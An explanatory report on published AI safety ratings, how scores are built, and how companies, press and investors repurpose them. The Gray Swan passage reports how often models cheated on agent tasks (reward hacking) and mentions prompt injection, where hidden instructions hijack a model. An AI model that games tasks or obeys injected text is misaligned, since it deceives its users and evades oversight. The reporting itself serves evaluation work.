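# How published AI safety ratings come to be used as marketing and investment signals

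## What are AI safety ratings, and how is a score built?

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that an outside body gives an AI developer, or one of its models, for safety or safety-related conduct. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Since 2023, university researchers have scored these companies on how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades their safety practices about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In December 2026, two private companies launched public safety scores for individual models.

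Outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI developers, so a short public grade is useful to anyone who has to compare them, such as a business choosing a model, a journalist, a regulator or an investor. A company with a good grade also has a reason to advertise it. Whether a grade can support these uses depends on what the rater measured and how it turned the measurements into a number.

### Indicators, domains and aggregation

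Many ratings are composite indexes, which are single scores that a rater makes by combining many separate measurements, called indicators. An indicator may be a test result, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses; a judgement about a document, such as how clearly a company defines the danger level at which it would hold back a model; or a plain fact, such as whether the company signed a code of practice.

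Raters often group indicators on one theme into a domain and grade each domain separately. Aggregation is the rule that turns indicator or domain scores into one overall score. A plain average is a compensatory rule, meaning a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A rater could instead cap the overall grade at that of the weakest domain, which would produce a different result from the same evidence.

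Company-level ratings cover a developer's policies and conduct, including what it promises, how it is organised and what it tells the public. Model-level ratings cover how a model behaves in tests. A developer with careful policies may still release a model that testers can easily trick, and a model may do well in tests even if its developer has no policy to protect staff who report dangers. Model-level scores also go out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model.

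### The FLI AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It published its first index in November 2024, with grades for six companies. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth, and on 2 December 2026 it was the newest edition listed among the recent projects on FLI's home page.

This edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Europe's Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI chose them partly by using the company Arena's public leaderboard of model capability from 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models (the most capable models), and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it in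 for one more edition. Developers outside the list were not graded, so the lack of a grade doesn't mean they did badly.

The index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how far a model helps people do harm, outside testing before release, independent review, rewards for finding flaws |
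| Current Harms | 9 | Results on four sets of public safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against later retraining, watermarking, user privacy, past incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published risk policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
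| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy, record of how the company treats staff who speak up |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

The Future of Life Institute rates companies, but its Current Harms domain includes test results for individual models. Some indicators in the Information Sharing domain have a looser link to safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A reader who disagrees with that statement would want to know that endorsing it counts toward the score, though it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains.

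#### Evidence

FLI collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is material the companies publish about themselves: technical reports that accompany new models, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, and interviews or testimony by their leaders. FLI added benchmark results, press reports and assessments by other research organisations. Investigative journalism revealed some practices the companies had not disclosed.

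To fill gaps in the public record, the Future of Life Institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing policy. Others covered testing by outside experts, including any financial ties between the testers and the company. The reviewers received answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, but not from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI.

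FLI then sorted the evidence by domain into grading sheets. The sheets also briefly describe Chinese regulation, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several US state laws. FLI included these descriptions as context for the reviewers, not as grading thresholds.

#### From evidence to grade

Seven outside experts graded the companies. They included machine learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and AI governance specialists. The experts graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one letter grade per domain.

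FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mainly on benchmark results while another gave more weight to lawsuits over deaths and self-harm. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could earn an A, or every company could fail. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) nevertheless presented the index as a semiannual ranking, with Anthropic on top.

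The calculation has two steps, both of them averages. FLI uses the US grade-point scale, on which A+ is worth 4.3, A 4.0, A- 3.7, B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' grades in a domain gives the domain score. The average of the six domain scores gives the overall score:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) ÷ 6

where each D is a company's score in one domain. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. A C may therefore mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D.

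These are the results for July 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
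| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's published report has two small inconsistencies. OpenAI's grade is C in the tables and C+ in the running text, with the same score of 2.28 in both places. The highest grade for Existential Safety is D+ in the tables and C- in the text. The figures above follow the tables.

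Readers cannot reproduce the overall scores exactly from the letter grades. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The average of the letters is lower than the published score for all nine companies. FLI may calculate the overall scores from exact domain scores and round each domain score down to a letter, which would explain this pattern. It would also explain why FLI reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment even though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+.

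The rounding affects the headline grades. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B- and xAI is 0.05 short of a D-. If FLI had rounded each overall score to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have received a higher grade, and only one company, Mistral, would have failed instead of three. The numerical score is therefore safer to quote, although two decimal places suggest more precision than a panel of seven people can deliver.

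The domains are weighted equally, so the four indicators in Existential Safety together count for as much as the ten in Information Sharing. Because the overall score is a plain average, strong disclosure offsets weak planning for extreme risks. If Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety fell from D+ to F, its overall score would drop by less than 0.3 and its overall grade would still be C+.

#### Limits that FLI lists

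The most important limit is that the Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies claim. It "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. If a company exaggerated how thoroughly it tests its models, the reviewers would base its grade on the exaggerated claim unless a journalist or whistleblower had already exposed it.

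Companies decide what to disclose, so FLI also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them. The reviewers disagreed on how to treat missing evidence. In Governance & Accountability, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. FLI left out topics where it expected too little public evidence. For example, it has no indicator for how much a company invests in protecting its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

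Benchmarks cover only part of the harm AI systems do. FLI advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, and says standard tests miss, among other things, psychological harm to users, effects on education and concentration of power. It also acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that weighting indicators freely makes the results somewhat less consistent.

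FLI writes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership. An investor who read the D- as a judgment of either company's management would be reading too much into it.

### Other AI safety ratings

**SaferAI's ratings.** SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and risk management, rates developers' published safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It assesses how well a framework identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, plans countermeasures and assigns responsibility. A company with a good score has a thorough policy on paper but may not follow it. FLI took its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI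 and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though FLI's own reviewers did the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large models that others can build on) on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The indicators cover topics such as training data, basic facts about the model, including its size, and how the company monitors use after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford reports a mean of 41, while Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives it as 40. The researchers asked companies to submit a report on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information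 themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Exame stresses that the score measures what a company discloses, not the quality of its model. A company could therefore gain points by openly publishing poor safety results.

**The Artificial Analysis Safety Index.** Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched this index, which scores individual models, on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, four of them public, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The fifth is the company's own and tests whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its safeguards. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. Refusals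 of harmful requests count for more because the harms are grave. The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns, among them cyberattacks, self-harm, the abuse of children, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, because the right answer on those is a matter of judgement or depends on context. The underlying list of risks comes from Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

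Artificial Analysis tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions, which affects how readers should compare their scores on this index. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without such filters. This is realistic, since a person with bad intentions could do the same. But if a company plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, the score doesn't measure the safety of that whole system.

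**The Frontier Hazard Tracker.** Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, also launched a model-level rating, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, 78 reports on individual models and nine risk areas, four of them catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control). Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's main page gives a result for each benchmark but no overall score. To test for reward hacking, for instance, Gray Swan runs a model as an agent on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports how often it cheats to complete them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

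The models rank differently from one benchmark to the next. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI did best on reward hacking, while two Google models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 62.8% on reward hacking, far worse than Gemini 4 Neon. These results can therefore support calling a developer "the safest" only if the claim also names the model and the hazard.

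FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, publishes a leaderboard as well.

### What readers can learn from each rating

The table sets out what the five ratings described above can and cannot support.

| Rating | Level | What a reader can learn | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Company, with some model tests | How a panel of experts judged nine companies' safety practices on evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Whether the companies' own reports are true; how newer models behave; how far the reviewers disagreed |
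| SaferAI | Company | How thorough a developer's written safety framework is | Whether the developer follows it |
| Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Company | How much a developer discloses about its models and practices | Whether the models or practices are safe |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Model | How well a model refuses certain grave requests while still answering harmless ones | Bias, manipulation or privacy risks; the developer's policies; how an open-weight model performs with added filters |
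| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Model | How often a model fails on a named hazard under Gray Swan's tests | How the developer governs itself; how the model would do on hazards outside the tests |

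## Why do advertisers and investors pick up safety ratings?

A business that buys access to an AI model can test whether the model writes good code, but it can't easily check whether the model would help an attacker or whether the developer would delay a release that worried its own staff. The developer knows far more about both, a gap economists call information asymmetry. A published rating is free to read, so it appeals to buyers and investors, and to any developer with a good grade to show them.

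### What a safety signal is worth

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that large businesses don't know how to measure the risks of the AI they buy, and that this uncertainty holds back adoption. They note that some AI suppliers have tried to keep sales up by promising customers unlimited compensation for losses. A safety grade that customers trusted would be a much cheaper way to reassure them.

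For investors, the paper gives a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Suppose an investor values an investment at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. If the expected return is 100, σ is 40 and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth 80 to this investor. If a good safety rating persuades the investor that σ is only 20, the value rises to 90 with the same expected return. This happens whether or not the rating is right.

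Tomei and colleagues add that λ is low when investors are excited about AI. With λ at 0.1, the same rating would add 2 instead of 10. They use the formula to illustrate an argument for market-based governance, not to measure what any real rating is worth.

Investors have financial reasons to care about safety. The Future of Life Institute lists several from the first half of 2026, including wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google. The US Commerce Department also ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release. But a high safety grade is not always good for revenue, since caution can also lose business. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

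### Why companies' own claims are not enough

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained, in separate papers, why sellers might reveal the quality of their products even if no law required it. Suppose five developers sell models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer who can't tell them apart. If all five stay silent, the buyer offers each the average, 60. The best developer can get more by proving its model is worth 100. The average of the remaining four is then 50, so the second-best developer has a reason to prove its model is worth 80. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and the buyer correctly concludes that its model is worth 20.

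The argument depends on strong assumptions: developers can withhold information but can't lie, they can easily prove their claims, and the buyer knows that a silent developer has something to withhold.

Results from the Future of Life Institute's company survey can be roughly compared with this prediction. In the winter 2025 edition, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The five that answered in July 2026 also took the top five places, although Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered. Two companies changed whether they answered between the editions: Meta began answering and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI stopped and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

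This fits the idea that reviewers treat silence as a bad sign, but there are other explanations. Answering the survey earns credit in itself, and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework. Four of the nine companies stayed silent in 2026, so the pressure to disclose was not enough to make every company respond.

The argument fails when buyers can't verify what companies say. A developer whose model is worth 20 can then claim 100 as easily as the best developer can, so a sensible buyer ignores both. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI said that "safety is core to how we build and deploy AI" (Los Angeles Times, *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity*, 2025), and Google DeepMind said it takes "a rigorous, science-led approach to AI safety." One company had a C+ and the other a C, but buyers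 couldn't tell which was which from these statements.

An outside rater can help, but only as far as it can check the facts. FLI has to take companies' official reports on trust, so its grades only partly solve the verification problem.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a rater that measures quality perfectly may have reasons to publish very little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 with a model of a single such certifier that charges sellers a fee and decides in advance what it will publish.

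Suppose the certifier announces only which of the same five developers have paid for a certificate. Buyers assume that a developer without one is the worst and offer it 20, while they offer certified developers the average, 60. A certificate is therefore worth 40 to every developer. If the certifier charges just under 40, all five pay, and it earns almost 200 without buyers learning anything. If it published exact grades instead, weak developers would have little reason to pay. With one fee for everyone, it could then earn at most 90, by charging the best three developers 30 each.

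Lizzeri's certifier reveals a little more when some products are so bad that buyers would be better off without them. It sets a pass mark that keeps those products out, but tells buyers nothing about the differences among products that pass. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

The main AI safety ratings differ from the certifier in Lizzeri's model. FLI grades developers even if they decline to take part, and it publishes a separate grade for each domain. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI developers, but Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations independently. Lizzeri's result is more useful as a warning about paid safety badges. A certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to offer a badge that nearly all of them can get, and a badge is easier to put in an advertisement than six letter grades.

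### The competition that raters want

Some commercial use of ratings is intentional. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", because competition may otherwise reward profits over safety. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top". The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the same phrase in a video accompanying its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

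One view is that the whole purpose of a rating is to make companies compete publicly over grades. A company that gains nothing from a good grade has little reason to work for one, so a rater should be pleased to see companies boast. The Future of Life Institute encourages this competition. It announced one edition of its ratings under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). It also tells each company how to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort", and lists the news outlets that covered earlier editions, including Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

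Companies show some signs of responding to safety ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised xAI to strengthen its draft safety framework, and advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to publish their whistleblowing policies. By December xAI had published a formal framework, and the other two had shared details of theirs. But new laws also gave companies reason to make these changes. FLI itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so it's hard to say how much its grades contributed.

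A company that wants to advertise a first-place rating only has to beat its rivals, which also limits the effect of competition. Anthropic led all three editions from July 2025 to July 2026 with a C+ each time, scoring 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. The indicators changed somewhat between editions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and three other companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development on their own if it became too dangerous during the same period.

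Repurposing, unlike this intended competition, means using a rating for a decision or claim that the rater didn't build it to support. Whether a use counts as repurposing depends on both the rating and the user. Gray Swan names businesses among the intended users of its tracker, and its licence lets others cite the results if they give credit. A business that compares models on one of the tracker's benchmarks is therefore using it as planned.

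FLI addresses its index to policymakers and the public. If Anthropic advertised that it had the highest overall grade in the July 2026 index, the claim would be accurate and would serve FLI's purpose. Using that grade to advertise Claude as the safest model would repurpose a rating of company practices. An investor who treated the grade as a forecast of profits or lawsuits would also be repurposing it.

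### How the press reports the FLI index

Most people who hear about a rating read a news story about it, not the full report. A few stories can show how a grade changes before it reaches buyers and investors, but not how often journalists make mistakes.

#### Old grades in a new story

Asianet Newsable carried a story from Stocktwits, a social network for investors, about FLI's "latest" index. The grades in the story exactly match the summer edition, but the story appears to date from December 2025. It gives the index's release day as Wednesday, as the Los Angeles Times did for the winter edition, whereas FLI's announcement of the summer edition is dated Thursday 17 July.

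| Company | Summer 2025 edition | Winter 2025 edition | Stocktwits story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C- |
| xAI | D | D | D |
| Meta | D | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | Not mentioned |

If Stocktwits published the story in December, it placed OpenAI a step below Anthropic when their letter grades were equal, and it reported failing grades for two Chinese companies that had just received a D. If Stocktwits published it in July, a day before the official release date, the grades were correct.

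The story left out a caution that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had printed beside the two failing grades. FLI explained that it gives credit for self-governance and information sharing, which Chinese business culture emphasizes much less, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

In its story, Stocktwits also gave investors the stock symbols of Alphabet and Meta. It reported that sentiment among its users was "bearish" about Anthropic and "extremely bearish" about OpenAI, meaning they expected the companies to lose value, although neither of the two was publicly traded. Stocktwits didn't claim that the safety grades caused this sentiment, but a reader who sees the two together could easily assume a connection.

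#### Two companies swap places

In July 2026 AFP, a news agency whose stories appear in many outlets, reported on the next edition. The English version on NDTV puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but FLI's table has Z.ai fifth with 0.88 and DeepSeek eighth with 0.47. An earlier paragraph in the same story also contradicts the NDTV order by placing DeepSeek just behind xAI, which came seventh. NDTV states that its staff changed only the headline, so the mistake probably came from AFP's text. AFP's French story, carried in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, has the right order.

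Correct ranks can also mislead, because they don't show how far apart the companies' scores are. AFP reported that Meta had moved up from sixth to fourth. In the winter edition, only 0.07 points had separated those two places.

The English story also shortened an objection from Mistral, which ranked last in the index, to a statement that the framework doesn't suit the company's approach to developing models. In the French story on Boursorama, Mistral argues that the index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them decide how to run them and can add their own safety controls. That argument matters to a buyer who plans to download a model and add such controls.

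The objection has weaknesses. Z.ai also publishes open-weight models and came fifth, and Mistral could publish a full safety framework, as FLI recommends, whatever kind of model it releases. Kolter says in iAfrica that a business that self-hosts an open-weight model wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

#### From companies to products

The Independent listed the companies in the right order in its report on the winter 2025 edition, but its picture caption described products like ChatGPT and Gemini as rated by researchers. FLI rates companies, so the caption turned a company rating into a product rating, as an advertiser would to sell a model.

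#### Reports that keep the context

Accurate coverage doesn't need much space. The Los Angeles Times gave the correct winter grades and explained in a few sentences how many indicators and experts they were based on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) included a short note on method, saying that the grades rest largely on public information and that four of the nine companies hadn't answered the survey.

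An article in the technology magazine eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), warns buyers that the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". It recommends using the index as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves and advises against using it as a product ranking. It also notes that FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the article appeared.

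eWeek advises businesses to ask suppliers for:

- current test results, and independent tests where they exist
- procedures for responding to incidents
- plans for monitoring a model after release
- an explanation of any important change to the supplier's safety commitments.

A business would still have to judge whether a supplier's controls and contract terms suit the work it plans to give the model.

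## How have AI companies used ratings in their marketing?

Since May 2024, IBM has used its scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index to market Granite, its family of language models for businesses. The index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), rates companies on disclosure. IBM has advertised both a moderate score, 64 out of 100 in 2024, and a very high one, 95 in 2025. This is one company's marketing, so it doesn't show how common such claims are in the industry.

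Several developers told the researchers that they took part in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index because customers had asked how transparent their products were, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on selling to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

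### IBM's score of 64

On 21 May 2024 IBM (2024) announced that Granite was "one of the most transparent LLMs [large language models] in the world". It used the same headline for a sponsored GovTech article aimed at readers in government, *IBM’s Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*. Directly under the headline, IBM says that Granite scored "a perfect 100% in several categories". It gives the overall score of 64% near the end, where it also says that three models did better.

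These figures are correct. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), which records IBM's answers and points, shows full marks in compute, methods and model basics, the three categories that IBM names, and lower marks in some of the others.

| Category | IBM's points | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | 7 |
| Methods | 4 | 4 |
| Model basics | 6 | 6 |
| Risks | 5 | 7 |
| Data | 6 | 10 |
| Data labour | 3 | 7 |
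| Data access | 0 | 2 |

The three perfect categories contain 17 of the index's 100 indicators. On the other 83, IBM earned 47 points, or 57%.

IBM also writes that Granite beat every model except StarCoder in the data category. Granite scored six of the ten points in that category, missing those for disclosing who created the data, its copyright status, its licences and whether it contains personal information. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), only StarCoder's developers scored on those four indicators. No other developer could therefore score more than six, so IBM's claim is true only if none of them tied with Granite.

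A company can get full marks in a category even if one of its answers is weak. The researchers gave IBM the point for disclosing how much computation it took to build the model, based on a figure of 240 teraflops. That figure appears to be the sum of two processing speeds. As a total amount of computation, it would be about a billion times too small for the 256 chips that IBM reports running for 2,208 hours. The full mark for compute shows that IBM answered each question, but a buyer would still need to read the answers to judge their quality.

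Granite placed fourth among 14 developers, so "one of the most transparent" is a fair description. It finished ahead of models from Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as CIO Dive reported at the time. But its score was only six points above the average of 58 and well below StarCoder's 85. "In the world" is also broader than the index, which covered only 14 of the 19 companies the researchers invited.

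### The "top five rank"

IBM used the 2024 result again when it announced that Granite had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe Granite's "top five rank" on the Stanford index as outside recognition of its "open approach", by which they mean open development and release under a permissive licence.

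IBM's marketing materials don't give the score or the year for its rank. IBM was not in the first edition in 2023 and came first in 2025, so the rank must come from 2024. That year, the researchers rated a Granite model that nobody outside IBM could download. They gave it zero points for full external access, and IBM acknowledged in its entry in the record that the model's weights "are not openly accessible". IBM also said in the GovTech article that it had sent its answers to Stanford before it open-sourced any model.

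The rank is real and supports the other claim, that Granite outperformed nearly all major developers. But the researchers gave IBM credit for documenting a closed model well, not for an open release, which had not yet happened.

For the certificate, the audit firm Schellman checked IBM's policies and processes for managing AI. IBM explains in a footnote on its main product page, *Granite*, that the certificate covers this management system. A customer who sees the certificate and the transparency rank together learns about IBM's procedures and documentation, but gets no test result showing how Granite behaves.

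### IBM's score of 95

IBM Research's 2025 post *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* gives the 95% score and the 23-point lead over the next-best model in its opening sentence. It openly describes transparency as one of Granite's selling points, and the certificate and outside ratings as "even further credentials to back up the sales pitch".

The figures are consistent with those of Wan and colleagues, who also found six indicators on which only IBM disclosed information. Companies that prepared their own submissions, as IBM did, scored considerably higher on average.

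On 9 December 2025, IBM Research published a post whose headline claimed that Granite had topped Stanford's list as "the world's most transparent model". The researchers had contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and StarCoder, the 2024 winner, was not on the new list. The index supports only the claim that IBM came first among those 13 developers.

IBM also advertises Granite's 95% as the highest score in the index's three-year history. It is the highest number, but the researchers significantly changed the indicators in 2025, so StarCoder's 85% and Granite's 95% come from different tests.

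IBM words its claims more carefully when it cites Gartner, a commercial research firm. In June 2026, Gartner named IBM a leader among suppliers of AI governance software. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, introduce IBM's interpretation of this result with "To us" and "In our opinion", so readers can distinguish it from Gartner's finding. IBM's posts about the Stanford index would be clearer if they made the same distinction.

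### Mistral's objection and its own advertising

After coming last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models. According to Boursorama, the company also considers the framework to be designed for closed models and says it complies with the EU's AI Act. AFP noted in the same story that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all ranked above Mistral, also publish many open-weight models.

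The objection is partly reasonable, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on a customer's own computers or stop the customer from retraining it to remove its safeguards. But the index also covers whistleblowing policy, legal structure and incident reporting, which have little to do with the kind of model a company releases.

Mistral also did badly on the Stanford index, even though that index gives credit for open weights. Wan and colleagues placed it in the bottom group with Midjourney and xAI, and its score had fallen by 37 points in a year. They rated Mistral Medium 3, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists as the company's flagship. Its weights were closed, so Mistral got no credit for the open models it also publishes. That explains little of the low score, because open weights are only one of the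 100 indicators. A lack of engagement may explain more, since Mistral did not submit a report in 2025.

In October 2026 Mistral advertised a more favorable result when it launched Mistral Large 4. It claimed the model was "among the top five models globally" on the Cyber Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Artificial Analysis publishes this index, which combines three tests of how well models perform cybersecurity tasks. The index measures capability, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe.

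| Model | DeepsecBench | CWE-Bench | CyberGym | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 27% | 68% | 74% | 56 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 26% | 63% | 79% | 56 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 57% | 78% | 53 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 20% | 56% | 74% | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 16% | 51% | 82% | 50 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 37% | 63% | 0% | 33 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 58% | 1% | 29 |

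The results support Mistral's claim, but Astra and Opus 5.5, in the last two rows, declined some of the tasks. Both beat Mistral's model on the first two tests and scored almost nothing on the third, CyberGym. The index matches a plain average of the three tests, so Astra would have overtaken Mistral with a little over 50% on CyberGym, and Opus 5.5 with a little over 65%. If both had done so, Mistral would have dropped out of the top five.

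Tom's Hardware doesn't explain why the two models declined. But a model trained to refuse dangerous cyber work will lose places on a ranking like this one, and a less cautious developer can advertise the place its model gains.

### How claims go beyond the ratings

#### A rank in place of a level

IBM led with its rank and its best categories when it scored 64, but put the score in the first sentence when it scored 95. Other companies can also choose which part of a result to emphasize. Anthropic could advertise its result in the July 2026 safety index as first place out of nine, which sounds excellent, or as a C+, which most people consider a mediocre grade.

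First place is the obvious result for a company to advertise, but it is most useful when customers don't look up the grade behind it. A customer who does may find NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which reports that Anthropic ranked first and that no company earned an A in any category.

Advertisers can also claim a higher rank by comparing a model with fewer competitors, and raters sometimes publish such comparisons themselves. Artificial Analysis described Mistral Large 4 as the "most intelligent model from outside the US and China". At least five open models from China scored higher on the same index of general capability.

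#### A sub-score in place of the total

A composite index gives companies many results to choose from. The 2024 transparency index covered 14 developers and 23 categories, so it had more first places than companies. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, OpenAI came second overall but led in Risk Assessment, so Anthropic and OpenAI could both truthfully advertise a first place from the same report.

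A company can quote a sub-score without misleading readers. A business that cares mainly about energy use, for example, has good reason to look at IBM's compute score and ignore the rest. But an advertisement that quotes a sub-score should name the category and give the total score, because otherwise readers may assume the company did equally well on everything.

#### An old rating for a new model

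Developers release models more often than the Stanford researchers publish ratings. IBM has repeatedly used a rating of one Granite model while promoting another.

| Where IBM cited the rating | Model the researchers had rated | Model IBM was promoting |
|---|---|---|
| GovTech article, 2024 | Granite 13B, closed weights | Newly released open Granite models |
| Launch of Granite 3.0 | Granite 13B, closed weights | Granite 3.0 |
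| IBM's announcement of its 95% score | Granite 3.3 | Granite 4.0 |
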